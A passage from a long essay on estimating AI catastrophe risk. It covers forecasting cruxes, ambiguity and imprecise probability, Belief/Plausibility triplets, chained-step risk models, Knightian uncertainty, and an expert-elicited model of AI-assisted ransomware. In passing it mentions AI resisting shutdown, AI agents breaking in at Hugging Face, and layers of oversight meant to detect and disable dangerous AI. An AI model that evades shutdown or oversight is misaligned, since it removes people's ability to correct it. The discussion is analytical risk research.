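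Part of the reason is that a coherent person's present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent therefore can't give more than a 10 per cent chance to any discovery that would raise her estimate to 1 per cent. If she gives it a 1 per cent chance, she is 99 per cent sure that the discovery won't be made and that her estimate will fall only slightly, to about 0.091 per cent.

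The 5 per cent is an average over answers, measured in percentage points, and it would look larger on another scale. If METR reported such abilities, the sceptics' median would rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent, while the concerned group's would stay at 25. The gap in percentage points would hardly change, but the concerned group's estimate would fall from 250 times the sceptics' to 25 times. Someone deciding whether to spend a billion on precautions might find the ratio more relevant, because the sceptics' expected loss would also rise tenfold. The AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 does not settle the question on its own, since a positive answer requires METR or a similar group to find all three abilities together.

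The most informative question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is sensible, because an event that persuades well-informed colleagues is probably important. But the question doesn't identify the event, and if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds, none of them may do so. Sceptics would not react at all if the named alignment researchers changed their minds.

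Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. Faster US growth, mandatory testing of AI systems and a partisan split over AI would not change the risk estimate of the median member of either group. Progress in AI capabilities would also make little difference. If AI solved new mathematical problems, the median sceptic's estimate would be 0.12 per cent instead of 0.10, and the median concerned participant's would be lower, at 20 per cent instead of 23.75. The surprising results on the tournament's benchmark questions therefore probably did little to bring such people closer to agreement.

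Several cruxes together might close more of the gap. If ten questions each closed 5 per cent of whatever gap remained, together they would close about 40 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask participants to combine answers, so nobody knows whether the effects would add up like this. They probably overlap, since superforecasters would also grow more worried if AI evaded shutdown. Most of the other questions were also weaker than the best one, and some would push the groups further apart.

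Participants could also read the same answer differently. Suppose an AI system resists being shut down. Someone who already expects AI to be dangerous may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic pictures a harmless case that met the wording of the question. In a related criticism of the method, *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes people as "thinking with different primitives", so a list of shared questions can miss where their views of the world differ.

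The groups were much closer on longer horizons. Nearly everyone expected AI to outperform people at most economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent among sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned. Sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause at least one of a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among the concerned. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about whether the danger would arrive before 2100, and few questions that can be answered by 2030 would show which group's timing is more accurate.

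### Looking for better questions

Rosenberg and colleagues may have missed the best questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each to name plausible events that would substantially change their own estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their risk estimates if it happened.

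McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was 11, but there were too few questions for the difference to be statistically significant.

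Even the answers to better questions would leave most of the uncertainty in place. The most informative question was whether, by 2050, AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. Its answer would remove, on average, 6.34 per cent of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction. The best question for 2030 was whether AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's people for more than a year, or stop at least 5 per cent of its voters from taking part in a national election. Its answer would remove 3.55 per cent, compared with 0.28 per cent for the best of the popular platform questions.

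These percentages describe how much one person would learn, so they can't be compared directly with the 5 per cent of the gap that the METR question would close. Both sides could learn a great deal from the answer to a question and still disagree as much as before. The sample was also tiny, and the forecasters made difficult conditional estimates quickly. All the experts were highly concerned about AI and all the superforecasters were fairly sceptical, so McCaslin and colleagues couldn't tell whether the two groups valued different questions because of their training or because of their views. In August 2024 the forecasting platform Metaculus opened some of the most informative questions to the public, in a series also called *Conditional Trees* (2024).

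Nobody has yet checked whether people revise their estimates as they said they would. A sceptic who said that a finding by METR would raise her estimate to 1 per cent might decide, when METR reports it, that it is less alarming than she had imagined. Researchers can check by asking the same forecasters for new estimates when the 2030 questions have answers.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a newer working paper from the business school INSEAD, starts from arguments instead of forecasts. It takes debates about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast and breaks each side's case into premises about definitions, facts, causes and values. These categories help show which disagreements a forecasting question can help resolve. An answer in 2030 could settle a disputed fact and might support one causal claim over another. It would not settle what counts as "losing control", and a difference in values should not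 affect anyone's probability of extinction.

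## Is one number enough to express what is not known?

Each forecaster in these studies gave one number for the risk of catastrophe. But two people who both say 10 per cent may know very different amounts, and what they know can affect their choices even when it doesn't change the number. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg (1961) described bets in which many people's choices don't fit any single set of probabilities.

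### Ellsberg's urns

In the best-known example, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are an unknown mix of black and yellow. Somebody draws one ball, and a winning ticket pays 100 dollars.

A player first chooses between a ticket that wins on red and one that wins on black. Most people choose red, which has exactly a one in three chance of winning. The player then chooses between a ticket that wins on red or yellow and one that wins on black or yellow. Most people choose black or yellow, which has exactly a two in three chance of winning.

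If probabilities guide these choices, the first implies that red is more probable than black. The second implies that black or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more probable than red. No probabilities satisfy both. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. If the ball is yellow, both tickets in the first choice lose and both in the second win, so yellow gives her no reason to prefer either ticket. If it isn't yellow, both choices are between red and black, but she chose red the first time and black the second.

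One reading is that she has made a mistake. She has no reason to expect more black balls than yellow ones, so she should give each colour a probability of one third and be indifferent in both choices. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued for this with a simpler urn that holds only red and black balls in an unknown mix. A player who may choose which colour to bet on can toss a fair coin to decide. If a share r of the balls are red, her chance of winning is 0.5r + 0.5(1 − r), which is one half for any r. So the unknown urn is as good for her as one she knows to be half red.

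On the other reading, she is responding sensibly to how little she knows. The black ticket might have no chance of winning, and whoever filled the urn might want her to lose. Ellsberg called the behaviour "deliberate and orderly" and thought that many reasonable people would not want to change it. Machina and Siniscalchi's (2013) survey of later research, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, treats such choices as violating the hypothesis that subjective probabilities can represent people's beliefs.

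Tossing a coin to choose a colour, as Raiffa suggested, works only because the player can bet on either colour for the same prize. An official deciding whether to pay for protection against AI can't choose her side of the bet this way. But the example does show that a player who dislikes unknown odds may pay for information she doesn't need if she overlooks the coin toss.

### A set of credences

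De Finetti assumed that a person has one price at which she would buy or sell a ticket that pays out if an event happens. Imprecise probability drops that assumption. The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book gave the theory its fullest early treatment, allowed her a highest buying price and a lowest selling price. If she would pay up to 20 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 and would sell it for no less than 40, her probability for the event runs from 20 to 40 per cent. At prices between 20 and 40 dollars, she would neither buy nor sell. A common model gives her a set of credences instead of one and updates each by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives.

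The safety tests from earlier show what a range can add. An engineer with a uniform prior who hasn't run a test gives the model a 50 per cent chance of failing the first run. After 50 failures in 100 runs she would still say 50 per cent. Suppose she starts instead with every Beta prior that has a total weight of two runs, whatever its mean. After k failures in n runs, her probability for a failure on the next run covers the range from

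k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2)

Before any tests, the range is 0 to 100 per cent. It narrows to 49 to 51 per cent after 50 failures in 100 runs, or to between 0 and about 2 per cent after 100 runs with no failures. Its width depends only on the number of runs observed.

The range narrows because each prior in the set counts for at most two runs, so the same data soon outweigh them all. There are no such runs for a forecast of extinction. Suppose a forecaster claims complete ignorance and admits every credence strictly between 0 and 1. She then sees a warning sign like the earlier one, which multiplies the odds in each credence by ten. Her odds already covered everything between zero and infinity, so multiplying them by ten leaves the range unchanged, and no evidence short of proof can narrow it.

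She can avoid this only by excluding some credences at the start. If her range is 1 to 50 per cent, the same warning sign moves it to between 9 and 91 per cent. Both ends went up, so she has learned something, but the range is wider in percentage points than before. Overwhelming evidence would bring both ends close to 0 or both close to 100 per cent, although the ratio between their odds would remain 99 to 1.

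The player's range of probabilities can also widen whichever answer she gets, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from the urn with red and black balls in an unknown mix. An assistant who sees both announces either that they match (heads with red, or tails with black) or that they don't. Before the announcement, the player's probability for heads is exactly 50 per cent. Afterwards, heads is as probable as red if they match, and as probable as black if they don't. In either case, that could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

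So she knows in advance that either announcement will make her completely unsure about a fair coin. Beforehand she would gladly pay 45 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 on heads, but afterwards, if she buys only when the whole range favours it, she would refuse. She might even pay the assistant not to make the announcement. Somebody with a single credence of 50 per cent in red would stay at 50 per cent for heads and would still buy the ticket. Defenders of ranges can answer that after the announcement a bet on heads is a bet on the urn, and that the player was right to dislike such bets.

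### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a different way to report ignorance. The method comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

In Lohn's example, somebody has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The theory's "Belief" in a star measures the evidence for it, which is 1/6 because one side certainly has a star. Its "Plausibility" is 1 minus the evidence against a star. Two sides are certainly blank, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Lohn puts the probability of a star at 1/3, the share of stars among the sides seen so far.

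The 1/3 assumes that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones. If each unseen side were as likely to have a star as not, the probability would be (1 + 1.5)/6, or about 42 per cent. Belief and Plausibility do not depend on either assumption, because they are the lowest and highest chances the die could have.

For AI risk, Lohn suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers give a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty of catastrophe, N is certainty of no catastrophe and I is ignorance, and the three add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

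A forecast of 25 per cent could then stand for very different states of knowledge. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] thinks she knows everything relevant, and both her Belief and her Plausibility are 0.25. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way, so her Belief is 0.001 and her Plausibility is 0.997. A policymaker who heard only "25 per cent" from each would not know that the second expert had so little evidence.

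But the two triplets yield the same probability only because Lohn calculates it as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. If the second expert divided her ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, she would say about 50 per cent. With so little evidence, Lohn's ratio is also sensitive to small changes. Raising C from 0.001 to 0.002 lifts the probability from 25 to 40 per cent, although the expert is still ignorant of more than 99 per cent of what matters.

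Triplets can show more precisely than probabilities where forecasters disagree. Lohn notes that the sceptical and concerned forecasters in Rosenberg and colleagues' study could in principle have had the same Belief in catastrophe. With triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], their probabilities would be 0.1 and 25 per cent, and they would disagree only about the evidence against. Nobody asked the forecasters for triplets, but Lohn thinks their Beliefs probably did differ, judging by the reasons they gave.

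However, any catastrophe that nobody has evidence against has a Plausibility near 1, including many that nobody should spend money on. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" for AI may motivate more aggressive policy. These numbers would be a poor reason for such policy unless officials compared them with the Plausibility of other dangers and also looked at Belief.

### Combining two experts

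Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent and another puts it at 20. Before combining these estimates, an analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85 and 80 per cent represent ignorance or certainty that there will be no catastrophe. Lohn also considers experts who claim to know everything but whom the analyst regards as only 30 per cent reliable. The analyst then multiplies their values for catastrophe (C) and no catastrophe (N) by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance.

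Lohn illustrates Dempster's rule, the theory's original method of combining evidence, with two witnesses to a murder. Mrs Peacock is 80 per cent reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard, while Miss Scarlett is 75 per cent reliable and accuses Professor Plum. The chance that only Peacock is reliable is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.20. The chance that only Scarlett is reliable is 0.15, and the chance that neither is reliable is 0.05. The remaining 0.60 would require both to be reliable, which is impossible because they name different killers. Dempster's rule discards this conflict and divides the rest by 0.40, giving a Belief of 0.5 in Mustard's guilt and 0.375 in Plum's. Yager's rule instead counts the conflict as ignorance, so the Beliefs stay at 0.20 and 0.15.

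For the two AI experts, the results are as follows.

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Same, with experts 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Same, with experts 30% reliable | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |
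| Same, with experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The same two forecasts can produce a Belief from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on the rule used to combine them. The first two rules are for experts with independent evidence. If both experts have read the same papers, their agreement is weaker evidence, and Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which gives a compromise between their views.

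The second row combines forecasts of 15 and 20 per cent into about 4 because the rule treats any forecast under 50 per cent as evidence against catastrophe, and two pieces of such evidence are stronger than one. That makes sense if both experts began at 50 per cent and moved down. If they began at 5 per cent and moved up on independent evidence, each has found a reason to worry, and Bayes' rule combines their forecasts into about 46 per cent. An analyst can't choose between 4 and 46 without knowing where the experts started.

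Dempster's rule can fail badly when experts conflict. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, whom Lohn cites on this, imagined two doctors examining a patient. One is 99 per cent sure of meningitis and the other is 99 per cent sure of concussion, and each allows a 1 per cent chance of a brain tumour. The rule discards the conflicting diagnoses, and because the tumour is the only one both doctors consider possible, the rule assigns it 100 per cent belief.

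Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming. He also accepts that asking for Belief and Plausibility doesn't avoid the central difficulty, since both are attempts to quantify what nobody can know. Experts might answer his questions less well than questions about probability, which they have practiced more, or they might answer them better if reliability is easier to judge than truth. His main aim is to help people think and talk about risk more clearly, and his two extra questions are useful for that even to someone who never applies a combination rule.

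### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can express ignorance using only probability. She gives a distribution over the chances of a star that the half-seen die might have, instead of a single chance. If she thinks each unseen side is equally likely to be starred or blank, independently of the others, the die has a one in eight chance of having one star, three in eight of having two, three in eight of having three, and one in eight of having four. The average chance of rolling a star is the 42 per cent from before, which is what she needs to bet on one roll. The spread shows how much she doesn't know. Seeing another side would move her average to 50 per cent if it has a star and to 33 per cent if it is blank.

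The lowest and highest values in this distribution are Lohn's Belief and Plausibility. The distribution also assigns a probability to each value, and Lohn objects to this. He writes that distributions are better than single numbers but impose a structure, such as a uniform or bell-shaped curve, that the evidence rarely justifies. He is right that nothing about the die supports "one in eight". The Bayesian can reply that anyone who bets on a star has to weigh the unseen sides somehow, and that an assumption is easier to criticise once it is written down. Lohn also had to make an assumption to get his figure of 1/3.

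Alexander answered in his Astral Codex Ten post that a listener can ask separately how much somebody knows. An expert could say "10 per cent, but I have thought about this for an hour", or say how much a particular discovery would change her estimate, as participants in the studies of cruxes did. This handles most practical cases, but the listener then needs more than one number.

Neither reply explains the choices that Ellsberg described. A distribution over possible urns still averages to one probability per colour. Savage's theory uses only that average for a single bet, so a Bayesian who knows how uncertain she is will still be indifferent between red and black.

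### Six uncertain steps

The spread matters more when a forecast multiplies several uncertain chances. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and each step has a chance of either 10 or 90 per cent. For each step, a forecaster considers the two values equally likely, whatever the values for the other steps.

| Steps with a 90% chance | Probability of this case | Risk of catastrophe | Share of the mean risk |
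|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/16 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| One | 4/16 | 0.09% | 0.4% |
| Two | 6/16 | 0.81% | 5% |
| Three | 4/16 | 7.3% | 29% |
| Four | 1/16 | 66% | 66% |

The mean risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent, but the median is only 0.81 per cent. One unlikely step is enough to make the product small, and a likely step can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 100 per cent. About two-thirds of the mean comes from the one case in sixteen in which every step is likely.

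*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a health economist's entry in a 2022 essay contest, applied this idea to real forecasts. The economist asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk how likely they thought each of six steps in a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was. The steps lead to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, assuming that somebody builds human-level AI. The average answers ranged from 57 per cent, for AI gaining enough power to disempower humanity, to 97 per cent, for strong incentives to build such systems. Multiplying the six averages gave an 18.7 per cent chance of catastrophe.

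The economist then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the resulting risks were below 3 per cent, and about one in twenty was 50 per cent or higher. The essay's headline figure was 1.6 per cent, a geometric mean. The ordinary mean of the same results was about 9.6 per cent.

To decide whether to guard against the catastrophe, the forecaster needs the ordinary mean. In the example with four steps, suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would remove the whole risk of losing 50 units. At the median risk, it would save only 0.4 units on average, less than it costs. But among 160 independent dangers of this kind, about ten would end in catastrophe, so taking every precaution would cost 160 units and prevent losses of about 500. The forecaster's probability of catastrophe is the mean, as it was for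 the bent coin, while the median ignores how high the risk is in the worst cases.

The geometric mean of odds is better suited to combining several people's opinions about one event. With equal weights and no ignorance, it matches Lohn's logarithmic pooling. It is not the right way to average over different possible states of the world, so 1.6 per cent isn't the probability to bet at. The economist concedes that people could dispute whether that figure represents fair betting odds, and puts more emphasis on the finding that more than half of the simulated worlds had a low risk.

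That finding can matter to someone who can learn more before acting. In the four-step example, suppose research could reveal whether the first step has a 10 or a 90 per cent chance. The mean risk would then be 1.25 or 11.25 per cent. At 1.25 per cent the precaution would save only 0.625 units on average, so the forecaster would not buy it. At 11.25 per cent she still would. The research is therefore worth up to about 0.19 units to her, which she couldn't have worked out from 6.25 per cent alone. The economist similarly recommends that funders find out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, and thinks the step at which AI gains enough power to disempower humanity is one of the best to investigate.

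Mixing answers from different people assumes that the steps are unrelated, which the economist lists as a major weakness. People who are pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about all of them. Suppose one person gives 90 per cent for each of the four steps and another gives 10 per cent. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 66 per cent and 0.01 per cent, which average 33 per cent. Mixing their answers at random gives a mean of 6.25 per cent. When the economist multiplied each survey respondent's own answers, the mean was about 17 per cent instead of 9.6.

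### Survival stories that nobody has thought of

A distribution over the chances of known steps does not account for steps missing from the list. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines this problem in *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical paper that describes four layers of protection. Technical obstacles might prevent AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happens, powerful AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people might detect and disable the systems that would destroy us. Catastrophe requires all four layers to fail. Someone with no idea about any of them might give each a 50 per cent chance of failing if the earlier ones have failed, which makes the risk 6.25 per cent.

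Grossi argues that even this person should give a higher estimate. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing systems have acceptable goals. If she thinks half of the possible methods of oversight depend on this, she should expect that half to fail whenever the third layer fails. Oversight then has a 75 per cent chance of failing in that case, and her estimate of the risk rises to 9.4 per cent. If she instead divides the methods into three equal kinds, including one that depends on a ban, her estimate is 10.4 per cent.

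There may also be ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. As an example of an overlooked possibility, Grossi notes that Bell Laboratories at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser because it saw no use for it in telephones. Adding one catch-all layer for "other survival stories", again with a 50 per cent chance of failing, halves the original risk to 3.1 per cent. If that layer contains four separate stories, each with the same chance, the risk falls to 0.39 per cent. The person's answer has varied by a factor of 27, although she has remained indifferent throughout. Grossi concludes that neither a number nor a range is likely to be justified, and that she can give only a probability conditional on what the catch-all layer contains.

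His catch-all covers only unknown ways to survive. There might also be an unknown route to catastrophe that bypasses every layer. If she gives that a 50 per cent chance too, the risk rises from 6.25 to about 53 per cent. This strengthens his conclusion that indifference can't settle the matter, but it also means unknown possibilities aren't a reason for a low estimate.

Attempts at protection can also change the risk they address. Grossi suggests that nuclear accidents led countries to cut back research on reactors, which left them with older and less safe designs. Similarly, a ban on AI research that eventually failed might leave people less able to oversee the systems that emerged. A model in which each layer either holds or fails cannot represent a failed attempt that weakens the next layer.

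### How much should a forecaster adjust for what her model leaves out?

People who allow for these unknowns to different degrees can misunderstand each other. In the forum post *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo writes that some people report what their own model of the future implies, which he calls the inside view. Others first adjust for what he calls Knightian uncertainty, meaning gaps in the model that they can't identify.

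Ngo imagines someone who gives a 90 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. A listener may assume that this figure has already been adjusted for how far such arguments can be trusted. The listener then thinks the speaker is claiming to predict an unprecedented event with great confidence, and replies that nobody can do that. Both get frustrated, and they never discuss the reasons for expecting a catastrophe. Ngo advises the speaker to say "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive", or to label the 90 per cent as an inside view. The listener can then examine the argument before the two agree on how far to trust such arguments.

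If people do give numbers, Ngo thinks the best format is probably a percentage for true, one for false and one for Knightian uncertainty, which is almost exactly Lohn's triplet. Suppose the speaker's model gives a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe and she trusts the model 60 per cent. She would report 54 per cent for catastrophe, 6 per cent against and 40 per cent unknown. Lohn's ratio C/(C + N) gives 90 per cent again, while splitting the unknown part evenly gives 74 per cent. Ngo observes that people often add the unknown part to the side without the burden of proof, which here gives 54 per cent for catastrophe.

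These three answers differ in what they assume will happen if the model is wrong. Her overall probability is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × f

where f is the chance of catastrophe if she sets her model aside. If f is 5 per cent, the total is 56 per cent, and if f is 80 per cent, the total is 86. One reply to Ngo's post made this point in words, arguing that doubt about a model is reassuring only if there are separate grounds for reassurance. Another commenter said that his inability to predict how AI would develop made him more pessimistic, because it suggested that controlling AI would be hard too. So a speaker who adjusts for Knightian uncertainty should say what she falls back on, as well as how far she trusts her model.

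Ngo suggests judging that trust by the kind of evidence behind the model, such as how long she has studied the subject and how many of her predictions have come true. Some commenters also wanted more from people who claim that nobody can know. One contrasted the bare claim with an argument showing that even a superintelligence couldn't predict a pinball's path beyond a certain number of bounces. The pinball argument has a stated limit and stated assumptions, so an opponent can attack it. Another commenter doubted that better wording would help much, because people often disagree about how much Knightian uncertainty is justified, rather than just misunderstanding each other.

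Ngo thinks the size of the adjustment often makes little difference to what people should do, since possibilities nobody can imagine rarely favour one plan over another. A commenter replied that the size still affects how confident people should be, and that some actions require near certainty. Someone might fund safety research at either 54 or 90 per cent confidence, but neither level would justify starting a world war.

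## How are AI risks estimated and acted on when data are sparse?

Governments and companies have to act on AI risks before forecasters agree how large they are. Severe nuclear accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their risk from past frequency alone, so engineers split a possible accident into steps, estimate each step separately and combine the results. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend the same approach for AI. They argue that an AI model's score on a test of dangerous abilities is only one input to a risk estimate, because it leaves out who would misuse the model, whom they would attack and how much damage they would do.

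### A ransomware model

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. The most fully documented is a ransomware attack in which a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public-facing software, copies its data, encrypts the originals and demands money.

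The researchers first estimated the damage such gangs would do worldwide in a year if they had no useful AI. They multiplied four inputs.

| Input | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 | Counts and survey figures, joined by assumptions |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Judgement between three rough calculations |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Estimated separately for each step | Judgement, informed by surveys of companies' defences |
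| Damage per success | $0.8 million | Ransom $50,000 to $400,000, recovery $0.3 to $1.5 million | Surveys and payment records |

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The researchers calculated the number of gangs from a chain of estimates. They estimated that about 700 criminals and gangs, known as affiliates, rent ransomware from its developers, and assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person gangs. They estimated that 40 per cent of the gangs attack companies of this size, that 40 per cent of those both copy and encrypt data, and that 29 per cent of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten.

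For the chance of success, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. The gang has to break in, run its own code, gain an administrator's powers, explore the network, spread to other machines, collect data, stay in contact with its software, send the data out and encrypt the files. The model assumes that the attack fails if any step fails, so the researchers multiplied the chances of the nine steps, each given that the one before it had succeeded:

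0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

They checked the result against a known total. The model implies that these gangs, with about 100 members in total, collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade collected ransoms at the same rate per person, the total would be about $600 million, fairly close to the $813 million victims paid worldwide in 2024. But a product can be about right even when two of its factors are wrong in opposite directions.

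### Where frequencies stop

Some of the inputs are close to frequencies. The recovery cost comes from a survey of companies of about the right size, and two sources both report that about 30 per cent of victims pay. But even these figures are unstable. In the same survey, the average recovery cost for companies of all sizes fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025.

Nobody can calculate the chance of success as a frequency, because nobody knows how many attacks were attempted. Gangs and victims reveal some of the attacks that succeeded but very few of those that failed. For the step of running malicious code, Murray and colleagues knew roughly how many companies had software that might detect it, but they had to judge how often the software would stop a skilled gang. They estimated a 50 per cent chance that the gang succeeds at this step, with a range from 20 to 90 per cent.

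A count can also be ambiguous. LockBit, a large ransomware operation, had about 190 affiliates and 2,500 victims over four years, or about three victims per affiliate per year. The researchers treated figures like this as successes per person, which gives a ten-person gang about 35 a year. At a 6.4 per cent chance of success, the gang would need about 550 attempts a year. If an affiliate is a whole gang, as it is elsewhere in their model, the gang would need only about 50. Their estimate of 200 attempts lies between the two, but the count can't show whether an affiliate is a person or a gang.

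### What AI adds

No data connect an AI model's test scores to a gang's chance of success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes a formula for calculating risk directly from abilities as desirable, but uses expert judgement instead, so from this point on the estimate depends on degrees of belief.

Murray and colleagues used two tests: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 flaws found in real software. They showed each expert a task and asked her to suppose that gangs had an AI able to do it and every easier task. For each input, she gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons and estimated again. When a new AI model solves harder tasks, an analyst can switch to the estimates the experts gave for those tasks.

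Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part, and they assessed only the ransomware scenario, which could require 50 estimates from each of them. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, such as a malware analyst.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then drew a value for each input from one expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. Each repetition used only one expert's answers, so pessimistic answers from the same person stayed together. The main simulation in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* had mixed different people's answers, which lowered the average result.

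With the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' answers gave estimates of yearly damage from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, about a 200-fold range. With an AI that could solve every task in both tests, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

Multiplying the most likely values for October 2025 gives about $260 million, roughly two and a half times the original $102 million, which was calculated the same way without AI. Most of the increase comes from the chance of success, which rises from 6.4 to about 11 per cent. The most likely value for October 2025 was given as $103 million, but that is the peak of a lopsided distribution and isn't directly comparable with the $102 million.

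Small improvements at each step can have a large combined effect. In the earlier study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts were asked only about developing and deploying malware. Their estimates suggested that the models of the time might raise the chance of success by 5 to 10 per cent, from a starting point of 25 per cent. If AI improved all nine steps of the ransomware attack by 5 per cent each, the attack would be 55 per cent more likely to succeed.

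The human experts expected AI to increase the damage far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts gave values up to 70 per cent lower for quantities such as the number of gangs. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. Their agreement is only weak evidence that they were right, because one language model playing five roles doesn't provide five independent opinions. Some of their answers implied that a more capable AI would cause less damage, although by definition it could do everything the weaker one could.

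Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They assume that criminals can get around an AI model's safeguards and that defences don't improve, which probably biases the estimates upward. They also leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which biases the estimates downward.

### Reporting how little is known

A reader learns more from a range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion than from the single figure of $102 million, but a forecaster can describe the uncertainty in more detail. In 1996 the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell set out six levels at which an analyst can treat uncertainty. The table follows Touzet and colleagues' summary of these levels, with ransomware as the example.

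| Level | What the analyst reports | Ransomware example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard | AI could help ransomware gangs |
| 1 | The worst case | The damage if gangs hit every company |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound for those most affected | The most that gangs could do to companies with poor defences |
| 3 | A best estimate | $102 million a year |
| 4 | A curve showing the chance that damage exceeds each amount | A 10% chance of more than $1 billion next year |
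| 5 | Several such curves | One expert says 1%, another 19% |

The curve at Level 4 combines chance with lack of knowledge. Level 5 separates them by showing how far the experts or data sources disagree. The two experts' answers still average 10 per cent, so their disagreement wouldn't change a one-off bet, as with the bent coin. But it would matter to an official who could pay for more research.

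Murray and colleagues' range doesn't fit neatly on this ladder. It shows how uncertain their experts are about the average yearly damage, but not how much worse than average a bad year could be. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a few enormous losses might account for much of the expected damage, and that experts find such losses hard to estimate by intuition.

Touzet and colleagues recommend aiming for the higher levels when the stakes are high, but this requires experts to make more judgements about things they know little about. If the experts all make the same mistake, their curves will lie close together, and the estimate will look more reliable than it is.

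The risk scientist Terje Aven suggests a simpler addition, which is to report the strength of the knowledge behind a probability. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain the idea in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, a study of how researchers test hiring software. An assessor might put the chance that an AI model gives inaccurate information at 25 to 50 per cent and grade her knowledge as strong, moderate or weak according to her data, methods and assumptions. If she has little data, she should grade her knowledge as weak even if her work is careful.

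In the ransomware model, knowledge of recovery costs might rate as moderate, and knowledge of how AI affects the number of gangs as weak. Researchers could use these grades to choose which input to study next. The grades are less useful for comparing forecasts of AI catastrophe, since nearly all of those would rate as weak. They also don't determine what an official should do. An official who hears "2 per cent, weak knowledge" might reasonably wait for better evidence, or take extra precautions because the true risk could be much higher.

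### Disasters missing from the list

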